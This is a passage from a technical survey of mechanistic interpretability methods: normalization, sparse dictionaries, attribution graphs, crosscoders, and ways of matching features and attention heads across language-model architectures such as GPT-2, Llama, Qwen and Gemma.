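Normalization, the rescaling before each read, differs slightly between model families. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their typical size, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction and the bias.

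The division makes each sender's contribution depend on what the others write. Suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles, so the stream has length 5. Dividing by 5 scales the first component's contribution to length 0.6. If the second component writes nothing, the stream has length 3 and the first component's contribution has length 1 after division, although its output hasn't changed.

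Counting normalization's division as part of the receiving node keeps the graph exact, as Tan and colleagues explain, because the messages add up before the division. If the division were part of the edge, no edge would have a fixed message. However, leaving it out of the edge means that the product of the write and read matrices describes a connection only up to a factor that varies with the prompt.

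Researchers often simplify the remaining steps by folding, which multiplies the next read matrix by the normalization's learned weight and moves the learned bias into the reading component's bias. TransformerLens does this by default when it loads a model. For LayerNorm models, it can also remove the average from everything that components write, since the next LayerNorm would subtract it anyway. None of this changes the model's predicted probabilities. The division remains because the divisor depends on the prompt, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

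Folding matters most for comparisons based on weights, because without it the read matrices omit a learned scale that may differ greatly between models. Folding can also affect tests that replace activations with zeros. TransformerLens moves each head's constant value bias into a single bias for the layer, so zeroing the head no longer removes that constant. Patching from a corrupted prompt avoids this problem because the constant is the same in both runs.

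### Normalization after attention

Gemma 2 normalizes the attention output again before adding it to the stream. OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs of attention and the MLP, and its components read the stream as it is. In both models, the heads of a layer together write

w ⊙ (h₁ + … + h_H) / rms(h₁ + … + h_H)

where hᵢ is the output of head i, w is the learned weight, and rms is the typical size of the entries. All the heads share one divisor. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, the two vectors could now be two heads in the same layer, and silencing one would increase what the other writes to every later component. Counting the normalization as part of the receiver doesn't help, because it happens before the output reaches the stream.

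A researcher can handle this in three ways:

- Merge the heads of each layer into one attention node. The graph is then exact, but it no longer shows which heads matter.
- Give the normalization its own node, with an edge from each head into it and edges from it to later components. This is also exact, but heads lose their separate edges to later components. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of edges falls from 50,610 to 11,779, with keys and values shared.
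- Keep each head as a sender and freeze the divisor at its value on the clean prompt. The outputs then add up as in GPT-2, but patched runs differ from what the model would really do.

Freezing the divisor seems the best choice for comparing heads with those of GPT-2 or Llama, provided that the researcher also measures the final circuit's faithfulness with the divisor free to change. The frozen and free results should differ less when head outputs are replaced with those from corrupted prompts than when they are set to zero, since the replacements are still of ordinary size. For EAP, the code also has to apply the divisor and the learned weight to each head's output. If it uses the output from before the normalization, head scores will be on the wrong scale relative to MLP scores.

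Normalization after the MLP doesn't cause this problem when the MLP is a single node, because the division involves only that node's output. It does cause the problem when each neuron is a node, because the neurons share a divisor, just as heads do.

Some models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them. Qwen3 normalizes them separately in each head, so the step fits inside the head's node. An earlier component that only makes a query longer then has no effect on attention, whereas in GPT-2 it would sharpen the pattern. OLMo 2 instead normalizes the queries of all heads in a layer together, and does the same for the keys. An edge into one head's query can therefore change the attention of every head in that layer, and a graph with separate query inputs cannot represent this.

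## Learned features as nodes

Heads and neurons are parts of a model's architecture, so using them as nodes means accounting for shared keys, gates and other differences between model families. A researcher can instead train a sparse dictionary on each model's activations and use the learned features as nodes, since the dictionary has the same form for every model. Researchers developed these dictionaries to address a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

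### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h from one place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few features. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a list of feature activations, often 32 times as long as h. The function σ keeps them from going negative and sets most of them to zero. A common version of the training loss is

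‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where λ sets the penalty for activity. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. A feature is one entry of z, together with its read vector (a row of W_enc) and its write vector (a column of W_dec).

A transcoder uses the same equations but takes in an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. An edge between two SAE features on either side of an MLP has to pass through that MLP's nonlinearity, whereas transcoder features replace the MLP. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) points out that the direct connection from an earlier feature to a transcoder feature is then the dot product of the earlier feature's write vector and the transcoder feature's read vector, which is the same on every prompt.

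A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one, with a separate write vector for each. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷₗ = Σ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, with k running from 1 to l

where aₖ holds the activations of the features that read at layer k.

| Dictionary | Takes in | Predicts |
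|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one place | The same activation |
| Transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP input at each layer | The outputs of all the MLPs |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations |

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features and more training text, the estimate is 3,844 hours.

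### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use the features to draw an attribution graph, which describes how a model reached its prediction on a single prompt. They start by replacing every MLP with the transcoder's prediction of its output. The result is a rough copy of the model. With 10 million features, the copy of an 18-layer test model had the same top prediction as the original on about half of the test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

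To make the copy exact on one prompt, they add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The nodes of the graph are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

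A = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛ→ₜ adds up every route from the source's write vectors to the target's read vector, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Suppose a feature at the word "Sally" has activation 2, and a head at the last token puts 0.4 of its attention on "Sally". If the source's write vector, the head's value and output matrices and the target's read vector multiply to 1.5, this route adds 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the edge.

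Because everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from constant terms, whereas EAP only approximates the effect of an edge. The two kinds of score also measure different things, because EAP compares the prompt with a corrupted one and an attribution graph does not. The graph therefore also includes features that would be just as active if the answer were different.

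The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that those into each node sum to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The graph's size depends heavily on the threshold. For one prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95 to 70 percent cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27.

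The rescaling also makes edge weights comparable across models. Doubling a feature's read vector and halving its write vectors changes none of the dictionary's predictions but doubles every edge into that feature, so raw edge weights from two dictionaries are not on the same scale.

### Which architectural differences disappear

With learned features as nodes, gated and plain MLPs both become lists of features with one read vector each, so there is no need to choose which of a gated neuron's two read vectors to match. Feature activations are never negative, so the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron's activation is no longer a problem either.

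Heads are no longer nodes. Each edge sums over all the heads that carry it, so the list of nodes doesn't depend on the number of heads or on whether they share keys and values. Freezing the normalization divisors, as suggested above for comparing individual heads, also handles models like Gemma 2, where the heads of a layer share a divisor.

Cross-layer features can hide some differences in depth. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" when each layer had its own transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features that read at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy like this one, the average path from the input to the output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If one model amplifies a feature over three layers and another over seven, each could end up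 with a single node for that feature.

The same merging can omit steps the model takes from the graph. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated Denmark features, and the two then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop, although the model may work this way.

Parallel blocks still affect which features can be connected. In a sequential model, a feature in layer 5 can affect a feature at a later token in layer 6 through layer 6's heads, but in a parallel model the earliest such target is in layer 7. Positional schemes also still matter, since Ge and colleagues keep the position node in their graph of GPT-2.

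### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features to the output but omits the induction step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because it follows the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

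This is a serious gap for comparing architectures, since many of the differences in the earlier sections concern queries, keys and positions. Two models could compute their attention patterns by completely different methods and still produce the same attribution graph.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the stream at the query position and the stream at the key position. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

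score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · M vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, vᵢ and vⱼ are their write vectors, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Ge and colleagues had used the same expansion on GPT-2 small a year earlier.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the expansion shows that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". On a multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct.

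The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge. This is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighboring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. As a result, edges pass through the real MLPs again and are no longer linear. In a comparison between GPT-2 and Llama, this brings back the difference between plain and gated MLPs that transcoders had removed.

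With rotary encoding, M also includes the rotation, so the same pair of features can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. In GPT-2, M is the same at every distance, and features carry the positional information. Ge and colleagues traced a previous-token head's attention to first-layer features that get this information from the position embeddings. The expansion covers only the scores, so it doesn't directly explain how the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the other positions' scores.

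In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries and their graphs, announced a tool from the OpenMOSS research group that combines query-key tracing with a learned replacement for the attention layers.

### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On one prompt, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. A feature that appears in only one model's graph may be part of the other model's error, so a comparison should report this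 score for both models.

Even a graph with small errors may describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs and could do so through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the measured effect (a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts). In a broader test, they perturbed the local copy and the real model in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the match became much worse over several layers, so the evidence supports individual links in the graph more than long chains.

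Dictionary size affects what counts as a feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into features for narrower contexts, and larger dictionaries split it further. A model with a large dictionary can therefore appear to use more specialized steps than a model with a small one. Researchers usually handle splitting by grouping related features into supernodes by hand, which works but adds another judgment that may differ between models.

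### The models that circuit-tracer supports

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs. It came with transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used it on Gemma-2-2B to repeat the Dallas result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas". When they suppressed the Texas features and boosted California features, the top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Since the two models have separate dictionaries, the match between them depends on human labels and the effect of the intervention.

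The PyPI page for a later version of *circuit-tracer* adds Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its features presumably stand in for a layer's router and all its experts together. The list doesn't include GPT-2 or Pythia, the models used in much of the component-level work.

The available dictionaries differ in kind and size. Qwen3 has only per-layer transcoders, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B have both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Gemma-2-2B's two cross-layer transcoders have about 16,000 and 98,000 features per layer, and Llama-3.2-1B's has about 33,000, so researchers comparing the two models have to use a Gemma transcoder with either about half or about three times as many features per layer as Llama's. Neuronpedia also hosts separate sets of SAEs for the newer models Gemma 4, Qwen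 3.5 and Olmo 3, most of them by one researcher, David Chanin.

### No common index

Feature graphs are hard to compare mainly because feature numbers are arbitrary. Head 5 of layer 3 specifies a position in both GPT-2 and Pythia, but feature 3,829 of one dictionary has no relation to feature 3,829 of another. Jaccard overlap is undefined until a researcher decides which features correspond. Comparing write vectors directly doesn't establish the correspondence, because two models' residual streams may have different widths, and even at the same width their directions have no shared meaning.

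Two dictionaries for the same model can be compared by their write vectors, and they often contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. TopK SAEs varied more across starting weights than SAEs trained with an activation penalty.

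Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found better agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if its write vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any write vector in that dictionary. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The difference from the 30 percent figure could come from the model, layer, dictionary size or matching rule.

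These figures limit what a comparison between models can find. Suppose a researcher draws the same circuit twice, using two dictionaries trained on one model, and a given share of the circuit's features have a match. If the graphs are the same size and matches are independent, the overlap is as follows.

| Features with a match | Jaccard overlap of nodes | Edges with both ends matched | Jaccard overlap of edges |
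|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.60 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 9% | 0.05 |

An edge overlap of 0.05 between Llama and Qwen would therefore not be evidence that they work differently. The real limit is probably higher, because the features in a circuit are not a random sample. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the signal. Removing stable features hurt the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tend to be rare and to respond to surface details such as word fragments.

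The unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in different dictionaries, so they aren't pure noise. Different runs seem to divide that shared region differently. Comparing regions instead of single features would avoid some false differences, but the nodes would be harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and built a dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. Doing this for each model before comparing them seems worthwhile, though it multiplies the compute needed for training.

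### Matching features by when they activate

Researchers can match features from two models by running both on the same text and pairing features that are active on the same tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M in *Towards Universality*. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention heads, so it can't be drawn as a graph of heads and MLPs. It carries information forward in a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token.

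An SAE with 24,576 features was trained on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia and Mamba. Each Pythia feature was then matched with the one, out of all Mamba's features, whose activations had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens. The search was repeated on a second Pythia model with a different random seed, and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia, to see how much of any mismatch came from the architecture.

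| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, new SAEs | 0.81 |

On this measure, changing the architecture lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Almost no neurons matched. A feature in layer l of Pythia usually matched one near layer 2l of Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12.

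Changing the architecture may reduce feature similarity somewhat more than these correlations show. Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many SAE features to search, which is likely to improve the best match by chance alone. The two models also share a tokenizer and training data, which is rarely true of two model families. The highest correlations are mostly for simple features that respond to a single token. Complex features usually reached only 0.3 to 0.8, even when they seemed to share a theme, because they were most active on different examples. Any fixed correlation cutoff will therefore show more agreement on simple features than on the abstract features that circuits often involve.

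Wang and colleagues went on to compare induction in the two architectures, using patching on Mamba's components. Mamba also links each token to the one before it and later retrieves the pair. But a local convolution, which mixes a few neighboring tokens, does the work of the previous-token head, and it stores the pair one token later than a transformer would. This comparison is qualitative, and they did not measure the overlap of the circuits. Matching features gives two graphs a common set of nodes, and their edges still have to be compared. (Researchers can also compare the graphs' recurring shapes, or motifs, which doesn't require matching features.)

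### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For two models A and B that read the same text, it computes a single list of feature activations from both:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

It then rebuilds each model's activation from that list with a separate set of write vectors. The loss is

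‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are feature i's write vectors in the two models. Feature i now has the same index in both. The lengths of its write vectors show where it belongs:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B, and 0.5 means both models use it equally. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the features fell into three clear groups. Out of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model.

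A drawback of the shared list for circuit work is that each feature has a single activation for both models on a given token. A model that never computed the feature could still receive a node for it because the other model did. Only the write vectors can show that the models differ on that feature.

Joint training may also favor shared features, because a feature that reduces the error in both models lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one. The penalty above partly offsets this, since a feature with a write vector of length 1 in each model is penalized twice as much as an exclusive one. TopK-style training has no such penalty. Each active feature takes up one of a fixed number of places whether it serves one model or two, so the pressure towards sharing should be stronger.

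### Crosscoders for different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) respond to this concern by reserving some features for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for A, features for B and shared features, and fixes each reserved feature's write vector in the other model at zero. Model A is reconstructed only from its own features and the shared ones, so training does not push its reserved features to become useful for reconstructing B.

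The crosscoders compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek. They had 131,072 features, with partitions of 5 percent reserved for features exclusive to each model, and were trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Because the tokenizers differ, the text first had to be aligned by expanding windows of tokens. For Llama and Qwen, the crosscoder explained 81.7 percent of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard crosscoder.

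To check that the shared features correspond, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and translated it for Qwen. They found the shared features whose Llama write vectors were most similar to this direction, then averaged those features' Qwen write vectors. Adding the average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in a similar way. This is good evidence that the correspondence works, at least for broad behaviors.

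The reserved features were tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. The crosscoder with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. In every design, exclusive concepts took longer to learn than shared ones, which supports the original concern.

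Real models have no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each supposedly exclusive feature, amplified the feature in both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The reserved features more often had effects that did not carry over to the other model. The clearest examples included a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

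Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied across five runs with different seeds and partition sizes. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and features for narrower Chinese political positions in two or three. "Exclusive" here means only that the other model has no matching direction, and Llama may well represent the same subject differently.

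Standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features. Reserving features for each model introduces the opposite bias, because the crosscoder fills these exclusive partitions whether or not the models differ that much. Matching separate dictionaries also tends to overstate differences, since unstable features go unmatched. A result is therefore more convincing when it goes against the method's bias, as when a standard crosscoder yields an exclusive feature or a feature matches across separate dictionaries.

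### Universal Circuits

The crosscoders above compare one layer of each model, so they give shared nodes without the edges of a circuit. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extend cross-layer transcoders to two models at once in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, and call the results Universal Circuits. The training loss rewards sparse features and unchanged model outputs.

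They trained these transcoders on pairs of large vision models, found the circuit each model uses to recognize a class such as "rabbit", and selected the features that both circuits contain. A few hundred shared features per pair were enough to retain 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. This result is valuable because it distinguishes having a feature from using it, which a crosscoder on one layer can't do. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model.

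The percentages are relative to the accuracy of the full circuits, so they don't measure how much of the original models' accuracy the shared features retain. Joint training may also have favored shared features, as it does in crosscoders.

It is unclear how well the method would work on language models. Two language models may split the same sentence into different tokens and predict different pieces of the next word, whereas two vision models can process the same image and choose from the same classes. Transcoders also replace only the MLPs, so a shared set of features could omit the most important steps in tasks like IOI, where attention heads perform most of the computation.

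## Matching nodes when depth and head count differ

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each. Both models have a head 5 in layer 24, but eleven layers follow it in Qwen and only three in Llama, so the shared index gives little reason to expect the two heads to have the same function. A researcher has to decide which nodes correspond before counting what two circuits share.

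Head numbers don't help match heads across models. All heads in a layer read the same stream and add their outputs to it, so swapping heads 5 and 9 along with their weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged. (If heads share keys, only whole groups, or heads within a group, can be swapped.) A 12-head layer of GPT-2 small has 479 million equivalent orderings, and chance determines which one a training run produces. Head 5 in one run therefore has no special relation to head 5 in another, even when the architecture is the same.

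Strict pairing would also leave at least 480 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads without a partner, because Llama-3.2-3B has only 672. Jointly trained dictionaries give the features of two models a common numbering, but heads are already part of each trained model, so a researcher can only match them afterwards.

Researchers don't need to match nodes across models when their question is about a relation within each model. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines whether models handle verb agreement with similar heads in different languages. It measures the similarity between languages inside each model and never compares head positions across models. This approach can't show whether two models have the same circuit.

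### Heads in retrained copies of one model

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads match between models with the same architecture. They trained 26 small GPT-style designs with 2 to 12 layers, each from different random starting weights, with 50 copies of each design up to eight layers and five of each design the size of GPT-2 small.

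For each head h in one copy, they looked in the same layer of another copy for the head h′ with the most similar attention pattern:

match = max over h′ of the average over prompts of cos(Aₕ, Aₕ′)

Here Aₕ is the matrix of attention weights that head h produces on a prompt, flattened into a vector. The head's stability is the average of this best match over all the other copies.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 percent of the way through the model. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly. Most heads still matched heads in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighboring layers.

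A poor match between the middle heads of Llama and Qwen may therefore have nothing to do with architecture. Head stability also depends on training choices. Switching from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which handles weight decay separately, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper designs and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Ignoring unstable heads is risky because, in later layers, they tended to matter more to the model's predictions than stable ones did, although these correlations were small and noisy.

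A score of 0.70 is hard to judge because unrelated heads can also score well. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can only attend to itself, so any two patterns have a cosine similarity above zero. For a head that spreads its attention evenly and a head that always attends to the previous token, the cosine similarity is √(Hₙ/n) on a prompt of n tokens, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. This drop may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

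The high scores in early layers need similar caution because heads there resemble one another, so almost any of them makes a good match. Middle-layer heads differ the most from their neighbors. The score also doesn't measure what a head writes to the residual stream, so two heads that mostly attend to the first token would match even if they write different things. The residual stream was much more stable across copies than the heads, although Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it.

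### Relative depth

The simplest rule pairs layers that are the same fraction of the way through their models. Layer l of a model with L layers corresponds to layer l × L′/L of a model with L′ layers. For layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, this gives 24 × 28/36 = 18.7, which falls between layers 18 and 19 of Llama-3.2-3B.

The main evidence for this rule comes from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025). Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations at the last token, then compared these lists across models. Two unrelated lists would share about half a percent of their entries.

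For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbors. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. So the neighbors change from layer to layer within a model, and similar changes occur in the same order in another model. In every pair of models, the best-matching layers were fairly close to those predicted by the relative-depth rule.

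But the rule is only approximate. Llama's layer 10 is 31 percent of the way through its 32 layers, so the rule would have given layer 13 of Gemma's 42, not layer 20, which is 48 percent of the way through. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers matched almost one to one, for roughly the first 15 to 20 layers according to Wolfram and Schein. The rule would instead pair layer 15 of the 70B model with layer 6 of Mistral. The middle layers of the 70B model corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral.

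Their statistical test found higher similarity near the diagonal for every pair of models, but the region counted as "near" is wide when depths differ a lot. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, it includes 49 of the 80 layers for each layer of the smaller model. The test is therefore good evidence that layers correspond in order, but weak evidence for any exact position. The pattern also depends on the text, and was weak when one model read English and the other read a German translation.

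Relative depth assumes that both models go through the same stages at the same pace. Parallel blocks can break this assumption, since a circuit that alternates between heads and MLPs may need up to twice as many layers in a parallel model. The rule also pairs every layer with a counterpart, even if the other model does nothing similar. It doesn't choose among heads, so head 5 of layer 24 in Qwen3-4B could match any of the 48 heads in Llama's layers 18 and 19. The rule seems most useful for narrowing the search before another method picks the head.

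### Functional role

Researchers can also match heads by what they do. For example, they can score any head in any model for induction with a simple test on repeated text.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used such tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They traced circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring EAP-IG edges that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They scored the heads in these circuits for four roles:

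- Induction heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text.
- Successor heads raise the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- Copy suppression heads lower the probability of repeated words that the model is already inclined to predict.
- Name-mover heads attend to the right name in IOI and copy it to the output.

The heads filling these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 0 of layer 11 replaced head 9 of layer 5 as the main successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady. Comparing two checkpoints of this one model by head position would have shown different circuits.

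To check whether the underlying algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads pass this on to the name movers, which then attend to the other name. The name movers and the copy suppression heads set the final logits. For each step, they computed

(effect of disabling the heads in that role) / (effect of disabling everything that could affect the same target)

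The ratio was above 70 percent for the last step and generally above 50 percent for the other two. It did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed, and it was also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a stable algorithm can move between heads, at least for one simple task in one model family.

Unlike the circuits of other sizes, Pythia-160M's had no duplicate-token heads. Circuits also tended to have more nodes in larger models, with correlations of 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. The suite has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation below about 0.8 could easily arise by chance. If the trend is real, a role that one head fills in a small model may be shared by several in a large one, and it is then natural to match the whole set of heads in that role.

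Role matching assumes that the researcher already has a list of roles and a valid test for each. This limits its use for MLPs, whose general behavior in these circuits is poorly understood, according to Tigges and colleagues. Two heads may also pass the same test but affect the task in opposite ways. Copy suppression heads help Pythia on IOI by suppressing the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small's original circuit they suppressed the right one.

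The method can also assign a head to a role that the model doesn't use, because some head will always have the highest score on any test. Tigges and colleagues guarded against this in their IOI analysis by requiring a head to score above 10 percent on the test and requiring disabling it to lower the logit difference. The second requirement needs its own baseline. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) illustrates this by comparing retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, with random heads in two models. The table gives average accuracy on math problems in four languages.

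| Heads disabled | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 13.1% | 42.0% |
| Top 50 retrieval heads | 4.2% | 13.1% |

Retrieval heads matter in both models, but in Qwen random heads produced more than half of the same drop. Without the random-head comparison, almost any set of heads would have looked important.

### Similarity of activations

Researchers can match components by their activations without a list of roles. They run both models on the same prompts and pair the components that respond most alike. The two models' activation vectors may have different widths, so the usual measures compare relations among prompts. For example, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when prompts that produce similar activations in one component also produce similar activations in the other.

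Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show two ways in which such measures find similarity where none exists. One comes from width. Take n prompts and two independent sets of activations with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, scaled to unit variance. The sum of their squared covariances should ideally be zero, but on average it is

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA between unrelated activations grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of prompts, n. Nearest-neighbor measures have a much lower chance level of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors.

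The other problem comes from searching. If a researcher makes M comparisons and reports the best one, the expected best score for unrelated activations can be as high as

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average score, σ measures the spread and C is a constant. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B have 1,008 pairs of layers and 774,144 pairs of heads. Going from layers to heads raises the second term by about 40 percent if the spread stays the same. A deeper model can therefore appear to have better matches simply because it offers more candidates.

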